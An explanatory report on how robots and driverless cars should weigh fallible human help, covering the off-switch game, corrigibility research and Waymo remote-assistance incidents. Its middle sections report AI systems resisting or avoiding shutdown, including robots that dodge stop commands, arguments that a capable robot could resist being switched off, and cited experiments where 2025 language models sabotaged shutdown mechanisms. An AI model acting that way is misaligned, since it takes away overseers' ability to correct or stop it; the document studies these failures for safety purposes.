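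A second person helps most when the two people's errors are independent. Cymek (2024) calculates in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that if each inspector finds 70% of defects, two independent inspectors should find 91% between them and three should find 97.3%. In practice, people change how they work when they know someone else is checking too.

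In one of Cymek's two experiments, which imitated the reading of breast X-rays, the second inspector could see the first one's marks and spent significantly less time searching than the first. In the other experiment the marks were hidden, and there was no sign of reduced effort, although pairs raised more false alarms than individuals. Pairs found more targets than individuals in both experiments, so even a less independent check was useful. A robot should probably still ask the second person without revealing the first answer.

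Hiding the first helper's answer from the second doesn't help if the question misleads them both. Suppose two helpers are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they will be right about 99% of the time when they agree. But if half of each helper's errors come from wording that misleads them both, that figure is only 94%.

A robot also gains nothing by asking a second person what the first one wanted. In *Help, Anyone?*, Bajones, Weiss and Vincze (2016) had pairs of people build Lego models with a robot that repeatedly got stuck or lost. The person who had given the last command was the most likely to help, followed by the person who was closer. The first tendency is useful when the robot's question is about that command. If the closer person answers instead, the robot may learn the wrong person's preference.

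### How much wrong feedback a robot can learn from

Some robots learn from a simple "right" or "wrong" after each action. If a share w of this feedback is wrong at random, each answer carries 1 − H(w) bits of information at most, where H is entropy. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, tested what this does to learning. They ran 1,000 simulations of each condition and counted the steps by which 99% of the runs had learned the task:

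| Wrong feedback | Information per answer | Steps to learn object sorting | Steps to learn a maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 503 | 393 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 892 | 871 |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | 4,065 | 5,681 |
| 50% | 0 bits | Not learned | Not learned |

When 30% of the feedback is wrong, each answer carries about an eighth of the information, and sorting took eight times as many steps. The maze took 14 times as many. When 50% is wrong, "right" is as likely to follow a bad action as a good one, so the robot can't learn anything from the feedback. Feedback that was wrong 90% of the time would be informative again if the robot knew to reverse it. In theory, the robot could therefore learn more easily from someone who always lies than from someone who guesses, but a prankster is unlikely to lie that consistently.

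Advice about what to do next can lose its value sooner. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), simulated learners that received correct advice 95% of the time did almost as well as those that received perfect advice. When the advice was correct 80% of the time, they did about as well as learners that received none. Najar and colleagues' learners tolerated up to 30% wrong instructions, but they also had a correct reward or correct feedback to learn from, which could reveal that an instruction was misleading.

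It also matters which answers are wrong. Many robots learn preferences by showing a person two attempts and asking which is better. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) compares two models of an unreliable person. The "stochastic" teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model:

P(person prefers A) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

This teacher picks the better attempt 52% of the time if the true scores differ by 0.1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. The "mistaken" teacher instead gives the wrong answer at a fixed rate, such as 10%, however obvious the choice.

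A robot that expects stochastic errors will misinterpret mistaken answers. Suppose one attempt scores 10 points lower than another because it broke a glass. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person would prefer the attempt that broke the glass about once in 22,000 comparisons. If an inattentive person prefers it 10% of the time, the gap that best explains their answers is only 2.2 points, since ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. The robot would greatly underestimate how serious breaking a glass is. Engineers can avoid this by including a fixed rate of slips in the model, if they know the rate.

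*CANDERE-COACH* (2024) trains a classifier to detect wrong feedback and relabel it. The method assumes that the error rate is known and constant, that good and bad actions are equally likely to be mislabeled, and that each action has only one correct label. The experiments on attention make a constant rate and equal errors hard to believe for real people, who become less careful over time and overlook failures more often than they report ones that didn't happen.

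### When a wrong answer becomes training data

If a robot stores a wrong answer and learns from it, the mistake can spread to later tasks, much as the poor physical corrections in *Q-OIL* could.

A robot might start with no preference between two bins for cups. It estimates the probability of the left bin as (number of "left" answers + 1) / (all answers + 2), and rules out any bin with a probability below 0.21. After three answers, all "left", the left bin has a probability of 0.8 and the right bin 0.2, so the robot rules out the right bin and stops asking.

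If the cups belong in the right bin and 10% of answers are independent slips, the chance of three wrong answers in a row is 0.1%. But if 10% is the chance that this person has misunderstood the question and will keep misunderstanding it, the chance of three wrong answers in a row is also 10%. The robot is then confidently wrong and has stopped asking the questions whose answers could correct it. If its software also records every attempt that nobody complains about as a success, its confidence will keep growing.

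Wrong answers have the opposite effect when engineers use them for calibration. With 100 labelled cases and a 90% target, conformal prediction takes the 91st lowest score as its threshold. If ten of the labels wrongly name an option that the model gave a very low probability, those cases get the ten highest scores, and the lowest of the ten becomes the threshold. The robot will then keep almost every option and ask about nearly everything. Engineers should have a second person check the calibration labels, even if checking all the training data would take too long.

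For training, the robot can store a probability instead of a fact. After the conversation about the burner, the record would be "68% off, 32% on", so the network would learn to keep its prediction uncertain. Automatic relabelling is riskier, because a classifier trained on the robot's past experience may treat a correct but surprising answer as an error. If the robot also stored who answered, when, and the exact question, an engineer could remove one person's answers and retrain the network.

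These records won't reveal a mistake that the robot no longer asks about. Asking at random times, as Skalse and colleagues proposed for calibration, could also uncover some of these mistakes. Ideally, the robot would ask someone who hasn't answered the question before.

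## Deciding when to defer to a person who makes mistakes

A robot that treats people's answers as evidence will sometimes calculate that the person is probably wrong. In the burner example, the robot still put the chance that the burner was on at 32% after a helper had said "off". If the helper had been right 85% of the time instead of 95%, the figure would have been 61%, and the robot would have had to choose between its own judgment and the helper's. People could not correct a robot that always trusted itself, but always deferring would make it repeat their mistakes.

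### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced this choice to a game with one move for the robot and at most one for the person. The robot has an action in mind, such as clearing the dishes from a table. The action is worth U to the person, which is positive if they have finished eating and negative if they haven't. The person knows U, but the robot knows only how likely each value is. Its aim is to get the person as much value as possible, and it has three options:

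- Act without asking, which is worth U.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Defer, which means announcing the action and waiting. The person then either allows it, for a value of U, or switches the robot off, for a value of 0.

The game treats disabling the off switch and acting without asking as the same move. In a home they are different, because someone can usually still stop a robot that has started clearing the table without asking.

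A rational person allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so deferring is worth whichever is larger, U or 0. That is never less than U and never less than 0, so the same is true of the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the expected value of deferring, and the right side is the expected value of acting or switching off, whichever is higher. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome, even if it is 99% sure the action is good. The person's decision works like a test of the action that is always right and has no downside.

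Deferring can be better than both acting and switching off only because the person's decision depends on U. If the switch let the action go ahead at random with probability q, regardless of U, deferring would be worth q × E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] (the value of acting) and 0 (the value of switching off).

### How many mistakes the robot should tolerate

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting without deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A perfect judge allows the action only when it is good, so deferring to one is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A person who errs 20% of the time allows a good action 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, so deferring to them is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4.

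If p is the chance that the action is good and e is the person's error rate, deferring is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1). With equal stakes, the robot should therefore defer when the person's error rate is below 1 − p, the chance that the robot would be wrong if it acted.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a person who errs 20% of the time | Break-even error rate |
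|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 4 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 6 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 7 | 10% |

As learning raises the robot's confidence from 0.6 to 0.9, the break-even error rate falls from 40% to 10%, and the robot stops deferring to this person. Stopping is right if the robot has become as reliable as its confidence suggests. If its actions are still good only 60% of the time, the top row applies, and acting on its own loses 2 points instead of gaining the 1 point it predicts. Current policies are often miscalibrated, so an overconfident robot could easily stop deferring too soon.

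When the stakes are higher, deferring is worthwhile even if the person makes more mistakes. If a bad action has a payoff of -50 instead of -10, a robot with a confidence of 0.9 should defer to anyone who errs less than 36% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. In their model, the person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 5, the person errs 12% of the time when the action is worth +10 or −10, but 40% of the time when it is worth +2 or −2. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from deferring is

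σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here S is how steeply, on average, the chance of approval rises with U, and C is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is therefore worthwhile when the robot is unsure and the person is more likely to approve better actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler's decisions would depend little on how well the car drives, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

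In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but reduced its value to the person, and that value fell more sharply when the robot had more actions to choose from. An engineer therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible.

### Two later versions of the game

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the normal distribution and the specific error curve, which they considered unrealistic. They showed that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value when good, its average value when bad, and the chance that the person judges correctly in each of those two cases. Deferring is worth

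P(good) × P(allowed, if good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(allowed, if bad) × average loss

This gives 4 for the example above. The paper's proof contains the correct formula, but the printed theorem uses the chance that the person stops a bad action instead of the chance that they allow it. The printed rule for choosing between acting and deferring is also wrong, and a robot following it would never choose to act.

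Separate error rates for good and bad actions matter because people tend to overlook a robot's failures. Someone who approves everything makes no mistakes about good actions but misses every bad one. In the example, this person has an overall error rate of 40%. The robot would appear to be supervised, but deferring to them is worth 2, the same as acting without asking.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that this analysis treats an irrational person as someone who tries to get the worst outcome. When there are only two options, every mistake means choosing the worse one, so the objection affects how the analysis is interpreted more than its arithmetic. Their more serious criticism is that the robot in the earlier model never learns what the person wants.

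In this version, the person first sends the robot a set of comparisons, for example between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot uses these to estimate how much the person would like a new recipe, and then makes it, does nothing or defers to the person. The person is *boundedly rational*, which here means they sometimes confuse options of similar value.

A robot has no reason to avoid deferring to a person who never makes mistakes. If the person does make mistakes, the robot defers only when it is uncertain enough about their preferences. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with 30 comparisons each. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's preferences, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Robots that kept a range of possible preferences sometimes did, and three ways of calculating that range gave similar results.

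However, if each question carries a penalty, a robot that is certain of the person's preferences never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes. In the earlier example, with a penalty of 1 per question, a robot with a confidence of 0.9 gains nothing by deferring to a perfect judge, because it expects 9 − 1 = 8 from deferring and 8 from acting. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep the off switch shouldn't penalise the robot for communicating. Their advice conflicts with training methods that penalise questions to save people's time.

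They also show that the person has no reason to lie, at least when their errors aren't random, because the robot is trying to give them what they want. This result doesn't cover a child who says "off" as a joke. The model also assumes that the robot knows how error-prone the person is, which is hard to estimate in practice.

### A wrong model of the person

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order from a person at every step. The robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, then does whatever best fits that estimate, even if the latest order was different. With a correct model of the person, the best robot of this kind never does worse on average than one that always obeys. It does better if the person makes mistakes, but only because it sometimes disobeys.

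A robot with a wrong model of what a person cares about can do more harm than good by disobeying. In simulations where ten features determined how much the person liked each action, a robot whose model left out some of these features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still learned what the person wanted.

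One of their abstract examples can be applied to a robot vacuum cleaner with low, medium and high settings. The robot's model scores each setting by a weighted sum of speed and suction, which both rise in equal steps. Whatever the weights, medium scores halfway between low and high, so it is never the single best setting. If a person orders medium because high wakes the baby and low leaves crumbs, the robot treats every such order as a mistake.

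Milli and colleagues suggest an initial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks how often it would have obeyed if it had acted on its model. If it would often have disobeyed a person's first order, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In simulation, ten rounds of this improved the results of robots whose models were missing features and did no lasting harm to the others. The check requires the robot to estimate preferences by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the preferences that make the orders most probable. A robot that does this also chooses the same actions even if it misjudges how often the person makes mistakes, whereas the theoretically optimal robot may not. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience until models of people are better.

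Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes an error that this check would miss. Suppose the robot's software records two different actions as the same one, and the robot always performs the worse of the two. During the trial period, its model seems to predict the person's orders perfectly. Afterwards, the robot does the wrong thing every time, and if the better action was shutting down, it never shuts down again.

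Carey's main example is a programming error. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the person knows which. In 10% of robots, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the software assigns +54 to the −50 outcome. These robots take the risky action whatever the person says, because both of its possible values seem better than 1. They lose 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other cases can't make up for this, since none is worth more than 2.

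The faulty robot is uncertain about the person's preferences, as the off-switch game requires, but every possibility it considers contains the same error. The proof that deferring is never the worse choice assumes that the robot's probabilities and values are correct, so it doesn't apply here.

### When the robot has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot defers because the person knows something it doesn't. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI safety reference site Arbital, points out that the robot might do better by avoiding being switched off, learning everything it can from watching people, and then pursuing whatever goal it has inferred. By then it would have no reason to defer. A capable robot could foresee this and resist being switched off from the start.

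This would be harmless if the robot ended up with the right goal. But the engineers may have given it a learning rule that leads to a wrong one. The robot might then be uncertain and cooperative for a while, but still end up as hard to correct as one that had the wrong goal from the start.

If engineers designed the robot to treat people's behaviour as uninformative, it would see nothing to gain by watching them, but it would also have no reason to think that a person reaching for the off switch knew anything useful.

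Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange about deference between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell replied that "keep watching" is an action, so unless the robot is certain that watching is harmless, it should announce that plan too and let the person veto it. He added that a robot could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had initially given the right one a probability of zero. If the robot's final goal were only slightly wrong, he argued, people would probably still be better off than if they had pursued their own goals unaided.

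Yudkowsky answered that the robot will stop deferring, even if it is still uncertain, once it expects no further evidence worth collecting. It will then act on the average of the goals it still considers possible. He thinks this average would be far from what people want under any learning rule that anyone knows how to write. According to Astral Codex Ten, the main question is whether the robot's model of human preferences can be wrong in a way that no evidence would correct. Missing features and sign errors are mistakes of this kind, so the strength of Russell's reply depends on the quality of the engineers' list of possible goals.

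A kitchen robot is unlikely to keep anyone from unplugging it, but it can still stop asking questions too early if its confidence rises faster than its accuracy. This happened with the robot that ruled out the correct bin after three wrong answers.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed this assumption but kept the shared goal and a person who reasons perfectly. In their main example, an AI assistant has a program that deletes files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

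| User's system | Program for 1.0 | Program for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, since the average of +3 and −5 is negative, and a user with version 2.0 should agree. The average payoff is (5 − 1)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs programs for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about programs for version 2.0, the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So bypassing the user is sometimes the best policy, even when neither side makes mistakes and both want the same thing.

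Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make every decision without any loss. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information or the assistant less can make the best assistant defer less often. Letting the assistant send a short message can also reduce deference, but if it can report everything it has observed, always deferring is again an optimal policy. In the example, the assistant could ask, "This program is for version 2.0. Shall I run it?" The user would then approve only the two good combinations, for a payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

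Garber and colleagues assume, however, that asking questions has no downside and that the person makes full use of what the assistant reports. A tired helper may learn nothing from a household robot's long report about steam, camera angles and burner positions.

### Always obeying a stop command

In each of these objections, the robot ignores a person because of its own calculations. With a fixed rule, such as always stopping when someone says "stop", the decision does not depend on those calculations.

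Suppose a robot is 90% confident that each of its actions is good, and a person who misjudges 20% of them, whether good or bad, supervises it. For every 100 actions, the robot expects the person to stop 18 of the 90 good ones and 8 of the 10 bad ones. It therefore expects 18 of the 26 stop commands (69%) to be mistakes, so if it treats "stop" as evidence, it will carry on. But if only 60% of its actions are in fact good, 12 of the 44 stop commands (27%) are mistakes, and carrying on is usually wrong.

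With the values from the earlier table, always obeying lowers the average score by 1 point per task if the robot's confidence is accurate, and raises it by 2 points if the true figure is 60%. If those are the only two possibilities, always obeying is worthwhile when the chance of overconfidence is more than one in three.

The rule also helped in Carey's example. He gave the robot a stop command that its software had to obey. The person could then tell every robot to take the safe action and stop any that took the risky one. The 90% of robots without the error earned 1 and the rest earned 0, for an average of 0.9.

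This worked only as long as the robot couldn't avoid the situations in which the command took effect. When Carey gave the faulty robot a way to avoid them, it did, and the average was negative again. Rewarding the robot for shutting down made even the correctly programmed version shut down, so it did no useful work. Making the reward for shutting down equal to the reward for continuing solved the problem if avoiding the stop command left the robot slightly worse off, but not if it left the robot slightly better off.

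Training can also give a robot a reason to avoid interruption. RLIF, for example, penalizes a robot when a person takes over, so the robot could learn to work where people can't easily reach it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes methods that instead make a system indifferent to interruption, or have it learn as if no interruption will happen.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) give the stop command strict priority in the robot's preferences. The robot compares options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. If obeying were instead worth 100 points, the robot would ignore the command during a task worth 150. The robot must also prefer stopping only when the person has commanded it, or it would have a reason to press its own stop button. Benavoli and colleagues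 acknowledge that this is hard to learn from examples of people's preferences. Taken literally, strict priority could also make a robot neglect its work to reduce a tiny risk of missing a command.

Instructing a language model to allow shutdown does not guarantee that it will. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which several 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when this instruction was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over other instructions. Carey recommends a small, separate stop module that engineers can check rigorously and that works even if the rest of the software is wrong.

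Fixed rules and deference based on uncertainty protect against different failures:

| Situation | Always obeying "stop" | Deferring when uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is confidently wrong and a person notices | The robot stops | The robot may carry on |
| The software that values outcomes has an error | Works if the stop module is separate | May fail completely |
| The robot is about to make a mistake and nobody is watching | No protection | The robot asks, if its uncertainty is high enough |
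| A person approves a harmful action | No protection | The robot can question the approval |
| A person says "stop" by mistake | The robot stops needlessly | The robot can carry on, if its model is right |

A robot can obey every "stop" but treat "go ahead" as evidence, because at home a needless stop usually does less harm than a wrong action. The exceptions are tasks that are dangerous to interrupt. For the toddler's car, "stop" should mean pulling over, and a robot carrying hot oil should put the pan down before it switches off.

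## Remote help for driverless cars when the answer is wrong or late

Driverless taxis on public roads ask people working remotely for permission to proceed, as a robot in a kitchen might. While a mistaken approval in the kitchen might melt a tray, a wrong or late answer to a taxi can endanger people who had nothing to do with the request.

### How remote assistance works

*Remote assistance* means giving a driverless vehicle information or advice from a distance while it does its own steering and braking. *Fleet response* (2024) describes how this works at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Suppose a car reaches a construction site where the cones are in an unusual pattern. It sends a remote agent a question about which lane the cones are meant to close. The agent can view live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a 3D view of what the car has detected,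 and can rewind the footage. The car combines the answer with its own sensor data. In harder cases, the agent can request that the car use a particular lane or propose a path.

The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and it usually solves the problem before anyone replies. If it stays stuck, Waymo sends someone to drive it away.

Other companies divide the work differently. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them about their remote staff. For Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, replied that staff can only advise, and that a truck that gets no answer will carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway. The other companies' replies show how much the arrangements vary:

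| Company | What the remote person can do | What happens if help is late or unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest lanes and paths | The car carries on deciding for itself and can pull over if the connection fails |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | The car stays stopped, and staff may go out to it |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | The car can pull over by itself; the company puts fewer cars into service when its staff are too busy |
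| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | The car checks the connection before it accepts direct control |

Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road, but as of February 2026 it had used it only in training. According to Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, the Chinese operators Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide do use remote driving. A remote driver can free a stuck car that would otherwise wait for someone to reach it, but video delays matter much more when a person is steering.

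Waymo sends each request to an available agent trained for that type of question, rather than having agents watch particular cars. The agent answers within seconds on average and can then take another request. Waymo told Markey that a car may request help as an extra check even when it could confidently proceed. This makes accurate answers more important, because a wrong one can turn a good decision into a bad one.

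Motional told Markey that it can also use plans reviewed by its agents to train its cars and share what they learn across the fleet. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote requests in 2022 and now account for about 6%, a drop Motional attributes to better lane changes and obstacle avoidance. But if an agent approves a bad plan and nobody notices, the whole fleet could learn from it.

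### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside approached a school bus in Austin, Texas, from the opposite direction. The bus was picking up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how a driverless Waymo passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and three others then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent its remote agents the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went past before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the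 vehicle behind it did the same. There was no crash.

The NTSB released this account on 3 March 2026, while it was still investigating, and had not determined a probable cause.

The car asked a specific question at the right moment, after it had stopped and before it moved again. A test that measured only whether a robot asks for help when it should would count this as a success.

The preliminary report doesn't explain why the agent said "No". The wording of the question may have contributed, since it asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and "No" could answer either. The agent may also have seen other vehicles passing and assumed that the bus wasn't loading. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that the passing vehicles prompted the car's question, but the NTSB gives only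 the order of events.

A slow connection is a less likely explanation. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median delay of about 150 milliseconds each way for its US centres. The bus's stop arms were out before the car asked for help and still out when the car drove off, so a slightly delayed image should have shown them too.

There is no public information on how the car weighed the agent's answer against its own sensor data. Its software may have assigned a very high probability to the signals being active but followed the agent's answer anyway. If so, treating the answer as evidence rather than as a command could have kept the car stopped. Or the software may have been unable to determine whether the signals were active. In that case, the car needed better detection of lights and stop arms, or a second opinion.

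All seven companies told Markey that their cars would not follow unsafe advice, but their examples are mostly about avoiding collisions. A Motional car won't carry out a suggested plan if it detects an object in the way, and a Waymo video shows a car waiting for a cyclist before taking a suggested path. In Austin, the agent was wrong about whether the car was allowed to move, an error that a car can't detect just by checking that its path is clear. The case shows that the safeguard can let an illegal manoeuvre through, but it doesn't show that the car would have hit a child who stepped into the road.

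The agent's one-word answer also makes it harder to claim that remote staff only advise. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, argues that supplying a single extra input can be enough to make someone a driver. He suggests that a Waymo could count as a partly automated car for the few tens of seconds while it asks for help. Waymo maintains that its software is in control throughout. Both descriptions fit what happened in Austin, where the software did the driving but the car set off again only after a person gave it the wrong information.

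Even rare errors matter in a large fleet. Suppose Waymo's cars ask 1,000 questions a week about school buses, half of the buses have active signals, and agents are right 99% of the time. Five cars a week would get a mistaken go-ahead. If a second agent had to confirm every "No", and the two agents' errors were independent, the number would fall to about one car every 20 weeks. But this would add about 500 questions a week, since agents would have to check the correct "No" answers too.

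Waymo told Markey that it withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining before the agent can return. That may help with a careless agent, but it would do little about a confusing question, which could mislead the next agent too.

### Other school-bus incidents

The Austin case is unusual because the wrong answer from remote assistance is known. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its first investigation over an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that came out of a side street, stopped at a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. The description doesn't mention remote assistance.

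In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on when they shouldn't have. Waymo's cars are designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and some then wrongly determined that they were in the bus's way. The cause Waymo gave did not involve remote agents. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. It had already installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025.

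Better answers from remote agents would not have corrected that fault unless the cars had asked for help. In January, the car did ask, and the problem was the answer it received, so fixing one kind of failure may not fix the other.

NHTSA had asked about remote agents before the Austin case. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, told Waymo to explain how its cars and agents decide whether a car may pass a stopped school bus. It also requested video of any remote assistance during each incident. That evidence could show how many cars made the mistake by themselves and how many had help from a person.

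On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation of whether a recall fixed the problem, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had counted happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total is hidden and that opening a query is not a finding against the company.

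Without the total, we can't tell from "most" whether the fix reduced the rate. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the eight weeks before Waymo completed the fix and 30 in the next 50 weeks. Most would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate fell from 2.5 to 0.6. Changes in the number of cars and the school holidays make the comparison even harder. But the later incidents mean that the fix didn't eliminate the problem, or that the problem had more than one cause.

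Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation, as happened in Waymo's first known incident of this kind, in September 2025.

Human drivers often pass school buses too. Five other vehicles did so in the Austin case, and School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites a survey's figure of about 39.3 million violations in a year. But one faulty software release can introduce the same mistake to thousands of cars at once.

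### When many cars ask at once

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The sudden rise in requests created a backlog, and some delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service in the area, told the cars to pull over, and returned them to their depots in waves.

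Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests or how long the cars waited, but a calculation shows how a backlog can form. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars. Suppose each answer takes 30 seconds and each car normally asks one question an hour. The agents can then answer at most 140 questions a minute, and the fleet asks about 50. If the cars ask independently, they will rarely ask more than 70 questions in any minute, so there will almost never be a queue.

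Suppose a city with 1,000 of these cars loses power, and each car there sends a question after every 4 minutes of driving. The other 2,000 cars still send about 33 questions a minute. If the agents answer those first, they can answer 107 a minute from the city without power. Each car there then gets an answer every 1,000 / 107 ≈ 9.3 minutes. It spends 4 minutes driving and 5.3 waiting, so about 570 of the 1,000 cars are waiting at any one time.

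The queue stops growing at that point only because a waiting car doesn't ask another question. With the same assumptions, these changes would shorten the wait:

| Change | Approximate time from question to answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.3 minutes |
| Half as many questions from the affected cars | 1.3 minutes |
| Half of the affected cars off the road | 40 seconds |
| Twice as many agents | 30 seconds |

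An average help rate doesn't show this risk, because a fleet with plenty of agents for an ordinary day can have far too few when one event makes hundreds of cars uncertain at once. The longer the queue, the more total delay each new question causes for other cars. A car that decides whether to ask as if no other cars needed help would therefore ask too often during a power cut.

Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars ask for help less often. It said it would give them information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Waymo had added the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment. Removing some will shorten the queue but also remove a chance to catch a car's mistake, so Waymo needs evidence that its cars can handle these junctions without help.

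Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and can reduce the number of available robotaxis, bring in more staff or transfer requests to another centre. These measures should work well if demand builds slowly, but they are less useful in the first minutes of a power cut, when the cars are already on the road.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the San Francisco jam looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. There is a good case for that view, because stopping to ask for help is reasonable for one uncertain car, and the company is responsible for planning for hundreds doing so at once. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that the jam shows why regulators need to set rules for remote assistance.

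Adding agents might not clear a jam. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Someone may therefore have had to move particular cars first, which is difficult if each agent sees only one car's question before taking the next from the queue. An agent might correctly tell a car that it is allowed to cross a junction without knowing that another robotaxi is blocking the far side.

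Even one stopped car can do harm if help comes too late. Stopping is a sensible default for an uncertain car on a quiet street, but not in front of an ambulance. School Bus Fleet reports that a police officer responding to a mass shooting in Austin had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) cites the incident as an example of the limits of remote supervision when people need urgent intervention.

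### The Senate inquiry

Senator Edward J. Markey's office published its findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* on 31 March 2026. All seven companies had refused to say how often their cars get human help. Waymo called the figures commercially sensitive and argued that the raw number of requests isn't a useful measure, because its cars resolve most of them before an agent replies.

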